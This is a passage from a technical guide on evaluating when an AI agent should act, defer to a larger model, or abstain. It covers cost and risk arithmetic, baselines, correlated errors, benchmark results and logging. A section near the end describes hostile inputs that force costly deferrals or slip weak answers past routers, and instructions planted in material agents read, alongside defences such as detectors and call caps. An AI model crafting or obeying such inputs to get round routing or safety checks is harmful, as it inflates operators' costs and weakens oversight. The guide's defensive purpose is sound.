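Suppose the held-out runs contain 1,000 steps. The agent executes the small model's action on 800 steps with a 2% error rate, defers 150 to the large model with a 5% error rate, and abstains on 50. It acts on 950 steps, so coverage is 95%. It makes 16 + 7.5 = 23.5 expected errors on those steps, so selective risk is about 2.5%. At 1 cent per small-model call and 10 cents per large-model call, the 1,000 small calls cost $10 and the 150 large ones cost $15, for a total of $25. Using the large model throughout would cost $100.

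The comparison policies need a few more invented figures. Suppose the small model alone would get 60 of the 150 deferred steps wrong, and 30 of the 50 steps where the agent abstains. The large model would get 1% of the 800 steps wrong and 30% of the 50. Across all steps, both models fail on the same 25. As before, each error costs $20 and each abstention $2.

| Policy | Coverage | Selective risk | Model cost | Total cost |
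|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model alone | 100% | 10.6% | $10 | $2,130 |
| Random deferral and abstention, same numbers | 95% | 9.4% | $25 | $1,913 |
| Tested policy | 95% | 2.5% | $25 | $595 |
| Large model alone | 100% | 3.1% | $100 | $710 |
| Oracle | 97.5% | 0% | $18 | $68 |

The tested policy beats the large model by $115 because it abstains on the 50 worst steps, which costs $100 and avoids $300 of errors. On the 800 confident steps, the small model makes eight more errors than the large one would. Those errors cost $160, which is more than the $75 saved on calls.

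Testing other thresholds would have revealed a better policy. If the agent also deferred the 800 confident steps and still abstained on the 50, it would spend another $80 on calls and save $160 in errors, bringing the total cost to $515. The original threshold is better only if an error costs less than $10.

### Irreversible errors and whole runs

One irreversible error, such as sending $5,000 to the wrong account, can lose as much as the cheaper calls save over about 67,000 steps. Showing that such errors happen less than about once in 67,000 steps would take about 200,000 test steps without one, so the operator has to rely on limits in software and separately report the number of errors that get through.

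Younesi reports that on 52 single tool calls, STEPGATE and a method based on agreement between samples both succeeded 82.7% of the time, but STEPGATE executed two wrong actions with risky consequences and the other method executed four. These counts are too small to rank the methods, but the success rate alone would not have shown any difference between them.

Small error rates add up over a run, so the operator should also report success per run. If the 1,000 steps made up 50 runs of 20 steps and errors were independent, about 62% of the runs would contain no wrong action, and about 22% would contain neither a wrong action nor an abstention. In *Multi-step SWE*, Zeng, Liu and Lin (2026) tested nine models on 69 chains of 5 to 15 programming requests, each building on the agent's own earlier code. Models often completed individual requests, but the best, Claude Opus 5.5, completed every request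 in a chain in only 18.5% of attempts.

### Reading the baselines

Comparing a policy with random deferral shows how much of its gain comes from choosing the right steps to defer. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested a cascade that called Claude Opus 4.8 when five answers from GPT-5-nano disagreed. With a threshold chosen on separate questions, the cascade scored 11.4 percentage points higher than random mixing of the two models at the same cost. As Chen added noise to the confidence signal, its AUROC fell from 0.90 to 0.51 and the cascade's advantage shrank from about 12 points to one.

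The oracle is harder to interpret because it benefits from luck. *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?* (Shi and Assunção, 2026) gives the example of two models that have a 70% and a 60% chance of succeeding on each task. An oracle that takes whichever attempt worked scores 1 − 0.3 × 0.4 = 88%. No router limited to one attempt per task could average more than 70%, since the first model is the better choice on every task. Running the first model twice and keeping any success would give 91%.

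Real coding agents behave much like this. Of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, the best of seven models solved 76.8%, and at least one model solved 86.8%. Shi and Assunção simulated models with the same abilities, ranked in the same order on every task, and found the same 10-point gap. A router trained on other tasks solved 0.4 percentage points more tasks than the best model (95% interval −1.8 to 2.9).

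Sending every failed run to a second model gained 6.9 points, but that policy allowed a second attempt at each failed task and relied on a perfect failure detector. An operator should add a baseline in which the small model retries wherever the tested policy defers, to separate the benefit of a better model from that of another try.

### Traps in the evaluation

Lin and colleagues found that errors are coupled along a run, so 1,000 steps from 50 runs carry less information than 1,000 steps from separate runs. Treating the steps of one run as independent evidence is a common mistake. If m steps come from each run and their errors have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the error rate grows by a factor of about 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With 20 steps per run and a correlation of 0.2, that factor is 4.8, which widens the margin of error on the 2.5% selective risk from one percentage point to about 2.2.

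The remedy is to resample whole runs. The operator draws 50 runs at random from the original 50, allowing repeats, and recalculates every measure. After several thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of each measure's results gives its interval. When comparing policies, the operator should keep each task's results together, as Younesi did. Repeated attempts at the same task should also stay together because, as Chatrath and colleagues point out, they aren't new cases.

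Another mistake is to choose a threshold and measure its performance on the same data. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) calls gains measured this way optimistic, and instead chooses the threshold on a random half of the data and evaluates it on the other half. *Economic Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) also keeps the two sets separate, with 250 examples in each. A threshold can meet the target by luck on the data used to choose it, so Chatrath and colleagues aimed five points above the target when choosing theirs.

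Leaving out the cost of discarded work makes deferral look cheaper than it is. In the worked example, the small model's unused proposals on 200 steps cost $2. But the waste can be substantial when a system abandons a long run and restarts it with the large model. In *The Handoff Tax*, the abandoned steps made up a fifth of the cost of a restart with the Claude models.

Judging a monitor by runs that its own alarms have changed is also misleading. Suppose a monitor raises 100 alarms, 60 of them in runs that would have failed, and the large model then rescues 40 of those 60. The records show only 20 failures after the 100 alarms, so the monitor appears to have been right 20% of the time, when the true figure is 60%. A better large model would rescue more runs and make the monitor look even less accurate. To measure the monitor itself, an operator has to ignore a random share of its alarms in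 a test environment and let the small model continue.

Old records are equally unreliable for testing a policy that intervenes during a run. Chatrath and colleagues could reuse saved audits only because review came after the agent had finished. *False Floors* (2026), a study of routing for safety, shows how much a policy can change what an agent does. An agent's flag rate was 15% with no defence and between 50% and 99% under four policies. The paper also cites an experiment that switched models early in live runs, which changed the next action in 74% to 77% of cases, compared with 6% to 35% in control runs.

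### TwinRouterBench

*TwinRouterBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, May 2026) offers both a quick test on recorded steps and a slower one on live runs. The recorded part has 970 steps from 520 tasks in five areas, including code repair, tool calls and meeting summaries. Each step has a label showing which of four price levels is the cheapest that can handle it.

To label multi-step tasks, the researchers started with a run in which a strong model had succeeded. Step by step, they replaced the model with cheaper ones and let the rest of the run finish. If the run still succeeded in no more steps than before, they kept the cheaper model. The lowest price level was enough for 71% of all steps, but half of the code-repair steps needed the highest.

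A router's score on the recorded steps depends heavily on how the benchmark counts failures. The researchers compared five ways of calculating savings. The router ClawRouter beat another, SR-KNN, under four of them, although it chose too cheap a model at some point in 38 of the 40 code-repair runs. Under the fifth, SR-KNN came out ahead, with savings of 56% to ClawRouter's 54%. That method gives no credit for a failed run and counts the run's full cost against the router's savings. This assumes that the user then pays for a full run with the strong model.

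The live part measures solved tasks and actual spending. These are the results on 100 software repairs:

| Policy | Solved | Spending on models |
|---|---|---|
| Router trained on the recorded steps | 75 | $25.66 |
| SR-KNN | 75 | $55.61 |
| The same router as in the first row, with fixed rules instead of training | 73 | $172.56 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 throughout | 74 | $54.73 |

The trained router cost 53% less than Opus and solved about as many tasks. Its untrained version cost three times as much as Opus, so a router can be worse than none. The saving doesn't clearly show that routing helps, because the router wasn't compared with a cheap model alone or with random choice at the same number of calls. In *Scrouting*'s tests, the cheapest model alone did as well as the router. The 100 tasks come from only two software projects, and the researchers didn't choose them at random.

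The router with fixed rules failed 39 of 40 runs on the recorded code repairs but solved 73 of 100 live tasks. The tasks differ, but the scoring rule for recorded runs probably explains most of the gap. That rule counts a whole run as failed if the router picks too cheap a level at even one step, whereas a live agent can often recover. The labels are also somewhat noisy. When the researchers repeated one labelled step from each of the five areas three times, four of the areas had one failed attempt. An operator can use recorded steps to discard bad routers quickly, but should rely on live runs for the final decision.

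### When conditions change

Tests on familiar cases are weak evidence of how a policy will behave when customers, tools or models change. *Accuracy and Robustness of Model Cascades Under Data Perturbations* (2026) describes two ways a cascade can fail on altered inputs. The small model may stay confident and keep cases it should have passed to the larger model, or lose confidence and pass on too many.

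More errors on confident steps usually cost far more than more deferrals. In the worked example, if the error rate on the 800 confident steps rose from 2% to 5%, the 24 extra errors would cost $480. If the agent instead deferred twice as many steps, the extra calls would cost $15.

A confidence score may become less accurate when the model changes. Cao (2026), in *Testing-Driven Reliability Audit of Trajectory-Based Early Outcome Prediction for LLM Agents*, studied a predictor that stops a coding run once it is 95% sure of success or failure. Cao applied it to agents absent from its training data. For most pairs of new agents, the calibration errors were similar, with median differences of 1.8 percentage points for predicted success and 3.9 for predicted failure. But the predictor overestimated GPT-5-mini's success by about 14 points and Claude Opus 4.6's failure by about 11, even after a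 correction for each agent's overall success rate. The pattern did not reappear on a second benchmark, where the data were too sparse to settle the question. An operator who changes models should therefore test the predictor on the new one. Widening the safety margin for every model would be unnecessary for most and could still be insufficient for a few.

A small amount of new data is often enough to correct an agent's confidence scores. *VLAConf* (2026) tested confidence scores for robots after changes to lighting, camera angle and the objects in view. The scores remained useful after recalibration on each new setting, although a few failures still received high confidence. Broad training data can also help. In *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026), a calibrator trained on seven other question sets had a calibration error of 0.118 on GAIA, compared with 0.142 for the same design trained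 on GAIA itself.

Policies with formal guarantees still need such tests, because the guarantees don't cover a shift in the mix of requests. Even without a shift, a small calibration set leaves some doubt. *RouteNLP* (2026) sets its thresholds to keep undetected bad answers below 5%. The observed rate on its 500 examples was 4.2%, with an interval from 2.5% to 6.6%, so the true rate could have been above the limit.

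An operator can test how the policy handles change before it happens by leaving one kind of request out of the calibration data and measuring the policy on it. For example, the operator could calibrate the refund agent on ordinary returns and test it on gift card requests. Further tests could use damaged tool results, as R2V's did, or the next version of the small model. The operator should report coverage, selective risk and cost separately for each condition, since an average over all conditions can hide poor performance in one.

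### Errors that both models make

No deferral rule can fix a step that both models get wrong. In Shi and Assunção's data, 45% of failures (448 of 994) came from the 64 tasks that none of the seven models solved.

Such steps limit what any router can gain, as in the earlier example of 200 refund requests. Chen writes the limit in terms of β, the share of cases on which every available model is wrong. The most that a router, vote or cascade that picks one of the models' answers can gain over the best single model is

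(1 − β) − accuracy of the best model.

In the worked example, β is 2.5% and the large model is right 96.95% of the time, so a perfect choice between the two models would add only 0.55 percentage points of accuracy. Reducing errors further requires abstaining, better information or a different model.

Chen measured β for pools of many models. All 67 models in one pool failed on 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%, and all 18 models in another failed on 5 of 63 programming problems. For each multiple-choice science question, at least one model answered correctly. But when Chen removed the options from 79 of those questions and asked for written answers, all the models failed on the same ten. An agent has to write its own actions, so results from multiple-choice tests probably make deferral look more promising than it is.

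An operator also cannot assume that two models are right because they agree. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors overlap more among accurate models, and among models that share a developer or an underlying design.

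A threshold may also be least likely to catch the errors that both models share. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* tested cascades in which a cheap model grades work and passes doubtful cases to a second grader. The second grader repeated the cheap grader's errors most often where the cheap grader was most confident, at rates of 81% to 93% on the tests with graded scales. A cascade keeps those confident verdicts, and passing them on would have corrected few of the errors.

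An operator choosing a large model should therefore measure how often it is right when the small model is wrong, as well as its overall accuracy. For the errors that remain, a rule in code or a lookup in the records may help more than another model, because their mistakes have different causes.

### Hostile input

Attackers can write input that raises an agent's bill by triggering unnecessary calls to the stronger model, or that makes a weak answer pass as a good one. *Forced Deferral* (2026) found that common ways of cleaning up images before processing did not stop the unnecessary calls in cascades that handle images, so operators need defences designed for routing.

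One defence is to keep the user's text out of the routing decision. *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (2026) recommends routing on information that the application controls, such as the type of task and the customer's account level. For the refund agent, the amount in the order record is safer than the customer's description of the request. Routing this way is somewhat less accurate, because the text may contain useful signs of difficulty. A confidence score is harder to protect, since the small model has to read the text to produce it.

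A filter can catch many attacks on routers. In *RerouteGuard*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a small detector to judge whether two requests belong to the same category, normal or hostile. It compares each new request with several known normal ones and takes a majority vote of the results. It detected over 99% of known attacks on four routers and wrongly flagged fewer than 2.5% of normal requests on average.

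That false-alarm rate still matters when attacks are rare. If one request in 1,000 is hostile, the filter would flag that one and up to 25 normal ones, so refusing every flagged request could turn away 25 customers to stop one attacker. Handling flagged requests with a fixed model and a strict limit on calls would be better. The filter also learned from known attacks, so it may not detect new ones at the same rate.

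Hard limits work even when detection fails. At the prices above, a cap of five large-model calls per run means an attacker can add at most 50 cents to each run's cost. Once a run reaches the cap, the agent should abstain on further doubtful steps, because executing the small model's actions instead would let weak answers through.

Using a cheaper model for the security check can weaken it. *ROPE* (2026) protects agents from hostile instructions in the material they read, and uses a language model to set the rules for each task. When Claude Opus 4.8 set the rules, 0.3% of attacks succeeded, compared with 1.6% to 5.8% for three cheaper models. With the cheaper models, the agents also completed only 20% to 23% of ordinary tasks, compared with 37% with Opus. For decisions about safety, *False Floors* recommends always using one strong model instead of letting a router choose. The refund agent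 would then use a fixed strong model for changes to bank details, however confident the small model was.

### What to log and when to recalibrate

An operator can repeat these tests only if the agent records enough about each step:

- the run, the customer and the step number
- the versions of both models, the prompt, the tools and the threshold
- the small model's proposal and its confidence, even if the agent discarded the proposal
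- the decision to execute, defer or abstain, and whether any random choice affected it
- the tokens and cost of every call, including cached and unused work
- the action's result, and whether the agent could have reversed it
- the outcome of the run, including what happened after an abstention

Staff should supplement the records by checking a random sample of executed actions, drawn from different runs. Errors on deferred steps tend to come to light because someone looks at those steps, but errors on confident steps may not. If the normal error rate is 2%, a sample of 400 actions will contain 14 or more errors only about 3% of the time. If the rate has risen to 5%, the sample will contain that many about 94% of the time, so 14 errors is a reasonable trigger for an investigation.

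Random checks also protect a router that learns from its own records. *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* warns of a feedback loop when a router's past decisions become its training data, and says an attacker could exploit the loop by sending many misleading requests. If the router always sends gift-card refunds to the large model, its records won't show whether the small model has learned to handle them. Running both models on a small random share of requests in a test environment provides the missing results.

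The work a change requires depends on what has changed, and Chatrath and colleagues distinguish three cases. If only the target or the prices change, the operator can recalculate the best threshold from existing records. If the definition of success changes, the operator can re-score old runs, provided the records contain the necessary information. If a model, prompt, tool or the mix of requests changes, the agent has to run again on new tasks. Until those results are in, the operator can lower the limits on what the agent may do without approval, or use the large model for more of the work.
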